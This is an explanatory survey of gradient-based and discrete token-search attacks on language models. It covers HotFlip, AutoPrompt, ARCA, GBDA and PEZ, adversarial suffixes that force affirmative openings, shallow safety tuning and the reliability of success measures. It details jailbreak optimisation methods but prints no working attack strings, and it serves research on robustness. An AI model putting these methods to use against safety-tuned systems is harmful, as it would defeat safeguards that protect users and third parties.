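# Why plain gradient attacks fail on safety-tuned language models, and how discrete search over tokens does better

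## How token inputs work and what an attack searches for

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Most developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers have been testing that training with automated attacks, programs that search for an input that makes the model produce what it would normally refuse. This kind of search is easy on image classifiers. The attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves some score fastest, and follows it step by step. On text, plain gradient descent almost never works against a safety-trained model. Methods that use the gradient only to shortlist changes, then test a random sample of them, succeed far more often.

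### Tokens, embeddings and one-hot vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, became a standard target for attacks. Its vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each token has a number that identifies a row in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 model. The network computes everything else from these embeddings.

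Looking up a token's row in the embedding matrix gives no gradient with respect to the token number. Token numbers are arbitrary and there is no token 17.5, so it makes no sense to ask how the output changes as the number rises slightly. The token can instead be written as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the same row as the lookup, because every other row gets a weight of zero. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) point out in *ADAPT* that this multiplication is differentiable, unlike the lookup. The model's behaviour stays the same, but we can now compute a derivative for every entry of the one-hot vector, including the zeros.

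Consider a toy vocabulary of four tokens, each with an embedding of two numbers. The current token is "dog", with embedding (1, 1), and the attacker wants to lower a loss whose gradient with respect to the embedding at this position is (0.5, −0.2). The one-hot gradient has one entry per token, which is the dot product of that token's embedding with (0.5, −0.2). Subtracting the entry for "dog" from another token's entry gives the predicted change in loss from replacing "dog" with that token.

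| Token | Embedding | One-hot gradient entry | Predicted change in loss if it replaces "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| dog | (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0 |
| tree | (0, 2) | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| blue | (−1, 1) | −0.7 | −1.0 |

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this calculation for attacks on text classifiers. It represents a swap as a vector with −1 at the old token and +1 at the new one, and takes the derivative of the loss in that direction. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position, whereas measuring the true effects would take a separate forward pass for each swap.

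The estimates are straight-line extrapolations, though. The gradient describes the loss only near (1, 1), but "blue" is two units away, and the loss may start rising long before that point.

### Safety tuning and access to the model

A language model pretrained on internet text learns to produce similar text, including insults and dangerous instructions. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions with good answers, and usually also with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Safety-tuned models learn to refuse harmful requests through this training.

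An adversarial input is one that somebody has optimised to make a network misbehave. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish such inputs from hand-written prompts that get a chatbot to play a harmful role. An optimised input doesn't have to mean anything and often reads as gibberish. In the most common set-up, the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a run of extra tokens that the attacker chooses by search.

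The attacker controls only part of the input. A chat application wraps each message in fixed markers that show who is speaking, and it may put the developer's instructions in front. Carlini and colleagues therefore let the attacker change only the user's message, so the marker that opens the model's turn always comes between the attacker's tokens and the answer. Some earlier attacks on text controlled the tokens directly before the output, which is much easier.

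Computing a gradient also requires access to the model's internals. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into grades. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the output tokens. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train it further. An outsider normally has white-box access only to models whose weights the developer has published, so nearly all experiments with gradient attacks use open-weight models.

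### The target loss

Gradient descent needs a number to push down, and "the model complied" is a verdict, with no slope to follow. Researchers replace it with a short target, a sequence of tokens t₁, …, tₙ that they want the model to output, and measure how improbable the model finds it. For an input x, fixed markers included, the target loss is

L(x) = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)].

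Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this loss in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* for the attack that most later work builds on. *Claudini* (2026), a comparison of more than thirty attack methods, also uses it, under the name "token-forcing loss". If a model gives three target tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. If the first probability is instead 0.001, as it might be when the model is likely to refuse, the loss is 7.24, nearly all of it from the first token. If the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, every target token has a probability above one half, so a model that always outputs its most probable token will produce the target exactly.

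The target is almost always the opening of an answer, typically a few words that agree to the request and repeat it. This is partly to save computation. Carlini and colleagues note that a fixed target needs a single forward pass, while scoring a freely generated answer means producing it token by token and then tracing gradients back through every step. Zou and colleagues add that prescribing a complete answer would be a mistake, since a model could comply in many different wordings and another wording may be far more likely. Targeting only the first word isn't enough either, because a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make a cheerful first word more likely. Their target therefore restates what the user asked for.

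All this assumes that a model that has begun to comply will continue. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base version of the model, which has had no safety tuning, to begin its answers with a refusal phrase. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they gave safety-tuned models the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. Along harmful answers, the next-token probabilities of tuned and untuned models differed mostly at the first few positions.

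Training gives the tuned model little reason to differ from the original beyond the first few tokens. Human-written example answers rarely start to comply and then refuse. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that training would penalise. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds a third cause, which is that tuning methods usually penalise distance from the original model, and changing a few early tokens can redirect a whole answer while adding little to that penalty.

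Qi and colleagues measured models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the tuning of current models as shallow, but it cites their paper for this, so it adds little independent evidence. It proposes training the model to assess a request before complying or refusing, which spreads the effect of tuning across the assessment. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the shallowness to language models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written. The affirmative opening is still a proxy for compliance, and it has proved a poor one on some models with stronger safety tuning.

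### Small steps and jumps

Carlini and colleagues ran the opening-words attack on models that accept pictures as well as text. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps along the gradient while keeping the result a valid image. They used a step size of 0.2 and at most 500 steps. The attack made all four models they tried, including one tuned with human feedback, produce the chosen toxic text in 100% of cases.

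So neither the target loss nor the safety tuning was enough to stop gradient descent. Images allow small changes. A pixel's brightness can go from 0.50 to 0.51 and the result is still a valid image. The gradient is accurate over such a short distance, and the attacker recomputes it after each step. Moving the embedding of "dog" from (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.05), by contrast, produces a vector that belongs to no token, so a user can't type it. The attacker can only jump to another row of the table. The comparison is imperfect because an image also gives the attacker many more numbers to adjust than a short suffix does, which Zou and colleagues count among the reasons why text is harder.

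Zou and colleagues gave every method they compared 20 free tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ possible suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. But there are only 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to swap a single token in a given suffix, including 20 that change nothing. Swapping two at once gives about 190 billion options.

At 1,000 forward passes a second, testing all 640,000 swaps exactly would take almost 11 minutes for one step of the search. Five hundred steps would take nearly four days, for one suffix. The one-hot gradient estimates the effect of all 640,000 swaps from a single backward pass. The methods that worked differ from those that failed in how far they trust these estimates and how many exact evaluations they use to check them.

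### Three measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack works, but researchers have defined success differently. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists several criteria then in use and warns that these differences make success rates hard to compare across papers. Three of these criteria matter for the history of gradient attacks.

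Under exact match, the strictest criterion, an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the target string token for token. Zou and colleagues assembled 500 such strings, between 3 and 44 tokens long. Exact match is a good test of an optimiser because the result needs no interpretation. It is a worse test of harm when the target is only the opening of a response, because the model can produce the opening and then refuse to continue.

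A second measure counts a response as a success if it contains no refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a version in which a response must contain none of 30 listed phrases, be at least 10 characters long and not be an error message from the provider. The check is instant and free, but it also counts nonsense, changes of subject and unusually worded refusals as successes.

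The third measure is whether a judge decides that the model complied. The judge may be a person, but is usually another language model that sees the request and the response. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic measures with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. Matching refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time and marked 64.2% of harmless responses as successful attacks. Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, agreed 90.7% of the time. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found similar agreement on 100 pairs, with 62% for keyword matching and 92% for a GPT-4 judge.

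Errors of that size can outweigh the real successes in a measured success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected measured rate as the true success rate times the share of successes the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly passes. If the phrase matcher's error rates from *JailbreakBench* carried over to an attack that truly worked 10% of the time, the measured rate would be about 67%.

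*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited judge models on attacked outputs using 6,642 human labels and found that they did only slightly better than chance on average. The human labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, so the sample leans heavily towards difficult cases and the figure doesn't estimate accuracy over all outputs. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a group of judge models also tended to call safe answers unsafe, even after calibration against human ratings.

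Even with a perfect judge, an attack's measured success rate depends on the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which a rival method scored 89% and the attack of Zou and colleagues scored 31%. The rival method needed only one success among 392 sampled responses per request, while Zou and colleagues' attack had a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on one try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

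## 2018 to early 2023: ranking token swaps by gradient

Researchers used gradients to search over tokens several years before anyone attacked a chatbot this way. Four methods from this period use gradients to estimate the effect of every possible token swap. They differ in how many of these estimates they check by running the model, and in how they choose the position to change. Their targets were classifiers and language models that had not been trained to refuse requests.

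### The first-order estimate

The one-hot calculation can also be written in terms of embeddings. Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position, e′ the embedding of a candidate to replace it, and g the gradient of the loss L with respect to e. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss around e by a straight line:

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + g · (e′ − e).

The predicted change in loss is therefore g · (e′ − e), the gradient at that position times the difference between the new and old embeddings. A single backward pass gives g for every position, and one matrix multiplication then scores the whole vocabulary. The term g · e is the same for all candidates at one position, so a search needs it only when comparing swaps at different positions.

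A toy example shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose each token's embedding is a single number e and the loss is e². The current token has e = 1, so the loss is 1 and the gradient is 2. There are two candidate replacements.

| Candidate's embedding | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss | True loss after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −8 | +8 | 9 |
| 0.2 | −1.6 | −0.96 | 0.04 |

The ranking puts the token at −3 first, although it would raise the loss from 1 to 9. The loss does fall as e drops below 1, but it reaches its minimum at 0 and then climbs, while the gradient's straight-line estimate keeps falling. For this loss, the estimate's error equals the square of the distance moved, which is 16 for the first candidate and 0.64 for the second. Two forward passes give the true losses, 9 and 0.04, so a search that keeps the candidate with the lower true loss picks the right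 token.

In real models, with embeddings of thousands of numbers, direction matters as well as distance. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a dot product mixes the two. A step of length 5 at 70 degrees to the downhill direction scores better than a step of length 1.5 straight downhill, because 5 × cos 70° is about 1.7. Its method therefore shortlists tokens by angle and considers the size of the step afterwards. This wouldn't help in the toy example, where both candidates lie exactly downhill and the step to −3 is too long.

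Exact evaluation can only reorder the tokens it tests, so the gradient ranking still has to put some good ones near the top. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, tested the ranking on a dense retriever, a model that finds relevant passages by comparing vectors. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. Such a ranking is useful for making a shortlist but poor at picking the best swap. Measurements on modern chat models came later.

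### Searching on estimates alone

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip (2018) to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time, so its tokens are characters. The attacker tries to raise the loss on the correct label, and any wrong label counts as a success. HotFlip does not re-rank candidate swaps by their exact loss.

HotFlip ranks every replacement at every position in a single list, so it chooses the position and the new character together. The list also includes insertions and deletions. Inserting a letter shifts the rest of the word to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a series of replacements and adds up their estimates. A series of N replacements corresponds to a vector of length √(2N), and HotFlip divides the total by that length so that long series don't rank higher just because they contain more replacements.

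To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partly edited texts and extends each of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept ten and let the attack alter at most 10% of the characters. The search computes a new gradient after every edit, but it scores a series of edits by adding up the estimates made along the way. If the estimate for one edit is too high, the score of the series stays inflated for the rest of the search. But the method takes little computation. With b texts in the beam and r edits, it needs on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes.

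The main target was a classifier that sorted news items into world, sports, business, and science and technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues fooled it on 98.16% of test items. When they required the classifier to be at least 50% confident in the wrong label, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Retraining the classifier on HotFlip's character changes reduced the attack's success rate to 69.32%. Retraining it on small shifts of the character embeddings, computed from the gradient, gave limited protection against these discrete changes, reducing the success rate only to 87.43%.

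Swapping whole words was less successful. Against a sentiment classifier, the method produced only 41 successful examples with one or two changed words, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The low rate is largely due to the rules that Ebrahimi and colleagues imposed to preserve meaning. A replacement had to be the same part of speech and have a similar embedding, and common function words could not be replaced. An attacker who appends a gibberish suffix doesn't have to follow such rules.

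Three of the four inventors soon extended the method to machine translation. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) made the best estimated replacement in every word of a German test set and compared the predicted rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 means identical order. They compared totals for whole sentences, so the figure doesn't show how well the gradient ranks rival swaps at one position. Longer sentences also received more changes, which may have raised both totals together, inflating the correlation.

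Ebrahimi and colleagues also moved their beam search closer to exact evaluation. The search has to run the model on each partly edited text to compute a new gradient, and this run also gives that text's true loss. They added only the estimate for the next edit to that loss, which worked better than HotFlip's sum of estimates.

The same experiments showed that the gradient doesn't always help much. The researchers measured damage by the drop in BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. On German text, replacing characters by gradient left a score of 4.50, against 6.87 for random replacements. But when the attack swapped neighbouring characters, random choices did slightly more damage than gradient-selected ones, leaving 4.74 against 4.94. Almost any typing error broke these systems. The gradient had a clear advantage when the attacker wanted a specific result, such as removing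 one chosen word without changing the rest of the translation. The researchers therefore recommended comparing attacks on specific goals. Forcing a language model to begin its response with chosen words is one such goal.

### Testing a shortlist exactly

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, combined the gradient ranking with computing the exact loss for a shortlist of swaps. They looked for a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same error when added to any input from a dataset, so they averaged the loss and its gradient over many inputs.

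The search starts from a trigger that repeats a neutral token such as "the". For each position in the trigger, it ranks the whole vocabulary by the first-order estimate and shortlists the best k tokens. Then, moving from left to right, it tries each position's k tokens in every trigger in the beam, computes the true loss on a batch of inputs, and keeps the triggers with the lowest losses. Wallace and colleagues used 20 to 100 candidates per position and a beam of one to five triggers. With 20 candidates and a beam of five, each position requires computing the loss on a whole batch up to 100 times.

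Testing more candidates greatly improved the attack on a sentiment classifier, even with a beam of one. A wider beam made little difference there but helped considerably against models that answer questions about a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues also tried moving each embedding a small step along the gradient and replacing the result with the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly than ranking swaps. In the toy example, after a step from 1 to 0.9, the nearest token would still be the current one.

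Wallace and colleagues also attacked a set of models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding a single word to the second sentence cut accuracy on pairs where it did follow from 89.94% to 0.55%. Much of this drop was due to the weakness of the models. People had written the training sentences specifically for the dataset, and certain words occurred almost exclusively in sentences with a particular label. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the gradient search and added three words that were strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, accuracy on one of the models fell to between 1.45% and 3.77%, nearly as low as with the search.

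The question-answering attack was more demanding because it succeeded only if the model selected exactly the false answer contained in the trigger. Triggers optimised on one model succeeded on 31.6% to 48.3% of questions, depending on the question type (why, who, when or where). Adding the false answer without the optimised tokens around it succeeded on 0.6% to 28.6%, so the search contributed much more here.

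Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used about thirty racist statements as target outputs and optimised a trigger of six tokens, with 100 candidates for each position. Of 100 texts the model then generated, 63 contained explicitly racist statements. GPT-2 had not been trained to refuse, and the attack didn't need to produce a particular string, since any output similar in content to the targets counted as a success.

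*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) uses almost the same search for a constructive purpose: to find out what BERT and RoBERTa learned in pretraining. These are masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text. Their answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a badly worded prompt can hide what a model has learned. Shin and colleagues therefore searched for the wording automatically. They placed a few adjustable tokens between the input and the blank, and looked for tokens that made the correct word more likely across many training examples.

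At each step, AutoPrompt uses a batch of examples to rank replacements for one of the adjustable tokens and shortlists the best k, with k set between 10 and 100 in the experiments. It then tests each shortlisted token exactly on a separate batch and keeps the best. Using a separate batch reduces the risk of choosing a token that suits only the examples used for the ranking. AutoPrompt also measures the prompt on held-out data after each step and returns the best prompt from the entire search.

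In the cleanest comparison, a standard test of factual recall, BERT's first choice was correct for 43.3% of the facts with AutoPrompt's prompts, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used one prompt per type of fact. On sentiment classification, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with an automatic prompt and 85.2% with a handwritten one. But AutoPrompt had also selected the words that counted as a positive or negative answer, so the token search doesn't account for the whole difference.

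The choice of position became important for later attacks. *AutoPrompt* describes the update for a single token. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021), which applies the method to relations between words, picks that token at random and rejects any replacement that fails to lower the loss. All the exact evaluations in a step therefore go to one position, and if no replacement there lowers the loss, the step leaves the text unchanged. Su and colleagues point out that in a two-token text, the next step then has an even chance of repeating the same tests. They call this random-position search "HotFlip", as other recent papers do, although the original HotFlip compares all positions at once. The 2023 attack of Zou and colleagues keeps AutoPrompt's ranking and exact tests but draws its candidates from every position.

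### Averaging gradients over random tokens

The last of the four methods, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), is designed to improve the ranking itself. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* to find undesirable behaviour before a developer releases a model. For example, an auditor might look for a harmless prompt with a toxic continuation without knowing either text in advance, so ARCA can change the tokens of both the prompt and the output.

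Gradient ranking misses part of the effect of changing an output token. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the gradient at an output token measures how that token affects the probability of later tokens, but not how probable the token itself is. At the last output token, the gradient of the log probability is zero. ARCA calculates the missing part exactly. One forward pass gives the log probability of every vocabulary token at the position being changed, and ARCA adds these values to the estimated effect on later tokens.

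The second change applies to prompts too. Earlier methods compute the gradient at the current token, and the estimate becomes less reliable for tokens farther from it. ARCA computes the gradient with each of 32 random tokens in the position, all in a single batch, and ranks the vocabulary by the average. Jones and colleagues conjectured that averaging reduces noise and gives a better estimate of the loss across the whole range of embeddings.

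The toy example shows how averaging can help. With the loss e², the gradients at −3, 0.2 and 1 are −6, 0.4 and 2, and their average is −1.2. Starting from the token at 1, this average predicts a change of +4.8 for the swap to −3 and +0.96 for the swap to 0.2, so the better candidate now ranks above the worse one. But the prediction for 0.2 has the wrong sign. That swap lowers the loss by 0.96, and a search that relied on these predictions would keep the current token. Averaging can improve the order without making the estimates accurate, so exact evaluation is still necessary.

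ARCA goes through the positions in turn. At each one it tests the 32 highest-ranked tokens exactly and keeps the best, making up to 50 passes over the text. In the main comparison, Jones and colleagues fixed the output and searched for a prompt that would make the model produce it exactly. The outputs were toxic comments of one to three tokens. The prompts had two to eight tokens and could not share any with the output. The models were GPT-2 (the version with 762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

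On three-token outputs from GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and GBDA, a method that applies gradient descent to mixtures of tokens, 4%. The output was fixed, so the exact calculation for output tokens did not affect the ranking, and Jones and colleagues attribute ARCA's lead over AutoPrompt to the averaging. Both methods tested 32 candidates at each step. ARCA computed 32 gradients to AutoPrompt's one but still finished much faster.

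The advantage was smaller on another task, finding prompts that made the model name a particular US senator. ARCA succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-2, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt, and 58% of the time on GPT-J, compared with 50% for AutoPrompt. When the program had to find a harmless prompt and a toxic output together, the exact calculation let ARCA succeed reliably, while AutoPrompt never succeeded.

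The 58% on toxic comments is a normalised rate that excludes every output for which no run of any method found a prompt. Across all three-token outputs, each method failed more often than it succeeded. Jones and colleagues note that some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because there may be no prompt that makes the model produce some outputs. A failed search alone doesn't show whether the method missed a working prompt or none existed.

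GPT-2 and GPT-J were also easier to attack than a chatbot, because neither had any safety tuning and the optimised tokens came directly before the output, with no chat markers in between. ARCA did far worse when other researchers tried it on chat models a few months later.

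## 2021 to early 2023: gradient descent on mixtures of tokens

The most direct way to carry gradient descent over from images to text is to create points between tokens. In this method, called a relaxation, each position holds a weighted mixture of tokens. The weights add up to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings. A real token is a mixture in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The attacker can run ordinary gradient descent on these mixtures, moving, for example, from 100% "dog" to 99% "dog" and 1% "tree". But a user can't type a mixture, so the attacker eventually has to turn each one back into a single token.

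*Knowing When to Stop* (2019) already used a relaxation of this kind to attack models with discrete inputs. GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023) later became the standard examples. GBDA optimises mixtures of tokens and picks real tokens at the end. PEZ converts to real tokens at every step but accumulates its updates in a continuous copy.

### Rounding error

Suppose again that each token's embedding is a single number e and the loss is e². The vocabulary has three tokens.

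| Input | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Half A, half B | 0 | 0 |

The mixture has the lowest possible loss, 0, and the gradient there is zero, so gradient descent stops. Rounding to either of its two equally weighted tokens raises the loss to 1, and this increase is the rounding error. The best real token is C, which has no weight in the mixture.

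Rounding to the token with the nearest embedding would find C here, but that rule can also fail, because the loss may rise more steeply in some directions than in others. Suppose each embedding is a pair of numbers (x, y) and the loss is x² + 100y², which is lowest at (0, 0). A token at (0, 0.3) is nearer to this point than a token at (0.4, 0), but its loss is 9, compared with 0.16 for the other token.

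Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, measured rounding error on language models. They placed one continuous embedding in front of a maths problem and optimised it to make certain words more likely in the model's reasoning. This worked, but when they replaced the embedding with that of the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its starting level. Using other measures of distance to choose the nearest token did no better.

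They then tried two remedies on an 8-billion-parameter model. The first was to add random noise at every step, which should favour solutions that tolerate a small shift. The optimisation converged even when the noise was about ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but the loss after rounding stayed high. The second was to round to the nearest token every 300 steps and then continue. The loss jumped at each rounding and then recovered, but the jumps did not shrink. The main limitation of these experiments is that they used a single position, and there may be no single real token with the desired effect.

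### GBDA

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduced GBDA, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack. GBDA keeps a table of scores, Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The table therefore describes a distribution over texts, which can be sampled by drawing a token for each position independently.

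GBDA looks for a table whose sampled texts have a low loss on average. Calculating that average exactly would mean running the model on every possible text, and backpropagation can't pass a gradient through a random choice of token. GBDA gets around this with Gumbel-softmax, a technique from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. For every score, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and adds g = −log(−log u). Picking the token with the highest total would now be equivalent to drawing from the softmax probabilities. Gumbel-softmax instead divides the totals by a temperature T and applies softmax again, so that token j at position i gets the weight

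w(i, j) = exp((Θ(i, j) + g(i, j)) / T) / Σᵥ exp((Θ(i, v) + g(i, v)) / T).

The model receives the embeddings averaged with these weights. All the randomness is in g, so the gradient can pass through the formula to the scores.

The temperature controls how close the result is to a real token. If three tokens have totals of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are as follows.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
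|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the weights approach a one-hot vector and the samples become ordinary draws of single tokens. This makes it harder for a mixture to get a low loss that no real token can match. For example, if a table gives A and B equal scores and C a negligible one, the average loss of its samples is 0.14 at a temperature of 2, 0.33 at 1 and 0.90 at 0.1. A table that puts nearly all the weight on C has a loss of 0.16 at all three temperatures. The relaxed loss therefore wrongly ranks the mixture of A and B ahead of C at a temperature of 2, but ranks them correctly at 1 and 0.1.

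A low temperature makes the gradient noisy. With two tokens, a small rise in one token's score changes its weight w at a rate of w(1 − w)/T. At a temperature of 0.1, this rate is 2.5 if the two totals are equal but only 0.00045 if they differ by 1. At a temperature of 1, the rates are 0.25 and 0.20. So at low temperatures most random draws give almost no gradient, and a few give a very large one. Jang and colleagues therefore started at a high temperature and lowered it to a small value above zero.

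*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measured this trade-off in simulations of interacting agents. At a temperature of 0.1, the estimated gradients were close to the exact one on average but varied widely. At 1.0 they varied little, but their average moved further from the exact gradient as the simulation ran. A temperature of 0.5 kept both problems small. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the estimator is unbiased for the relaxed loss but biased for the loss on real tokens, which is what matters to an attacker. A variant called straight-through Gumbel-softmax runs the model on the one-hot choice and uses the soft weights only to compute the gradient. The model then never receives a mixture, but *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade-off between bias and noise for this variant.

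Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that a low temperature also doesn't make the score table settle on one token. If tokens A and B have equal scores, low-temperature samples will be nearly pure A half the time and nearly pure B the other half. This can be a serious problem in longer texts, because GBDA draws the token at each position independently. If each of 20 positions has a 90% chance of getting the token the attack needs, all 20 will get it in only about 12% of draws.

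Guo and colleagues used GBDA to fool text classifiers while preserving the meaning of the text. Their loss rewards a wrong label and penalises text that is improbable under a language model or differs too much in meaning from the original. The table starts with a high score for each original token, and GBDA takes 100 gradient steps, averaging over ten samples at each step. It then samples as many as 100 real texts and runs the classifier on each until one gets the wrong label. Guo and colleagues note that some of these texts may fail even after a successful optimisation, because the relaxed loss is an approximation.

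The attack reduced accuracy to below 10% in almost every test on three models. On news topics, BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%. An earlier attack that used only the model's outputs had reduced it to 10.6%. For a fairer comparison, Guo and colleagues optimised the table on GPT-2 and then tried up to 1,000 draws from it on BERT, which reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.8%.

These results are partly due to the final round of sampling, which is a random search with exact evaluation. If only 5% of the texts drawn from a table fool the classifier, 100 draws have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that does. The goal was also easy, since any wrong label counted as a success. Jones and colleagues found that GBDA did far worse than ARCA at making GPT-2 produce an exact output. Carlini and colleagues later tested GBDA on problems they knew had solutions.

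### PEZ

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, wanted to find useful prompts automatically. A "hard" prompt consists of real tokens, while a "soft" prompt is a sequence of continuous embeddings. Optimising a soft prompt and rounding it at the end risks a large rounding error. Some earlier methods avoided this by rounding after every gradient step, but they could get stuck when the step was too short to reach another token. PEZ keeps a continuous copy of the prompt and repeats three operations:

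1. Find the real token nearest to each embedding in the continuous copy.
2. Run the model on these real tokens and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to their embeddings.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous copy.

At the end, it outputs the tokens nearest to the copy. Wen and colleagues took the idea from neural networks with binary weights, which are more accurate when training keeps a continuous version of each weight.

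In the three-token example, suppose PEZ and a method that rounds after every step both start at B, where the gradient of e² is 2, with a step size of 0.1. The first step takes both from 1 to 0.8, where the nearest token is still B. The rounding method goes back to 1 and never leaves B. PEZ keeps the 0.8, computes the same gradient at B again and moves to 0.6, where the nearest token is C. The rounding method would also reach C with a step size between 0.15 and 0.85, but above 0.85 it would jump back and forth between A and B forever.

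PEZ doesn't stay at C, however. The gradient there is 0.8, so each step lowers the copy by 0.08. After 12 more steps, the copy is at −0.36 and the nearest token is A. Several of those updates point the wrong way for the copy itself. At −0.2, for instance, the loss would fall if e rose, but PEZ uses the gradient from C and lowers the copy further. The final text may therefore be worse than an earlier one. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and kept the best prompt from the whole run.

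The main application was finding a prompt that would recreate a given picture. The loss came from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image. Wen and colleagues searched for eight tokens that matched the picture, gave them to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and used another CLIP model to compare the new picture with the original. On a collection of web images, PEZ's average similarity was 0.697, compared with 0.707 for a specialised tool that used a captioning model, a large bank of phrases and about 77 tokens per prompt. On celebrity portraits, PEZ scored 0.602 and the tool scored 0.558.

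Two methods that round after every step scored 0.688 and 0.689 on the web images, so keeping a continuous copy made little difference. Soft prompts optimised for CLIP scored only 0.408. They worked poorly in Stable Diffusion, even though it used the same text encoder as CLIP. Williams and colleagues later found that although PEZ and the other optimisers they tried raised the CLIP score, captions from an ordinary captioning model often produced images closer to the originals.

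Wen and colleagues also searched for ten-token prompts that would make GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) a better classifier. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt variant, rounding after every step | 87.6 | 74.4 | 87.8 |
| FluentPrompt, rounding after every step with added noise | 88.3 | 74.6 | 87.4 |
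| PEZ | 88.1 | 77.1 | 87.7 |
| Soft prompt | 93.4 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

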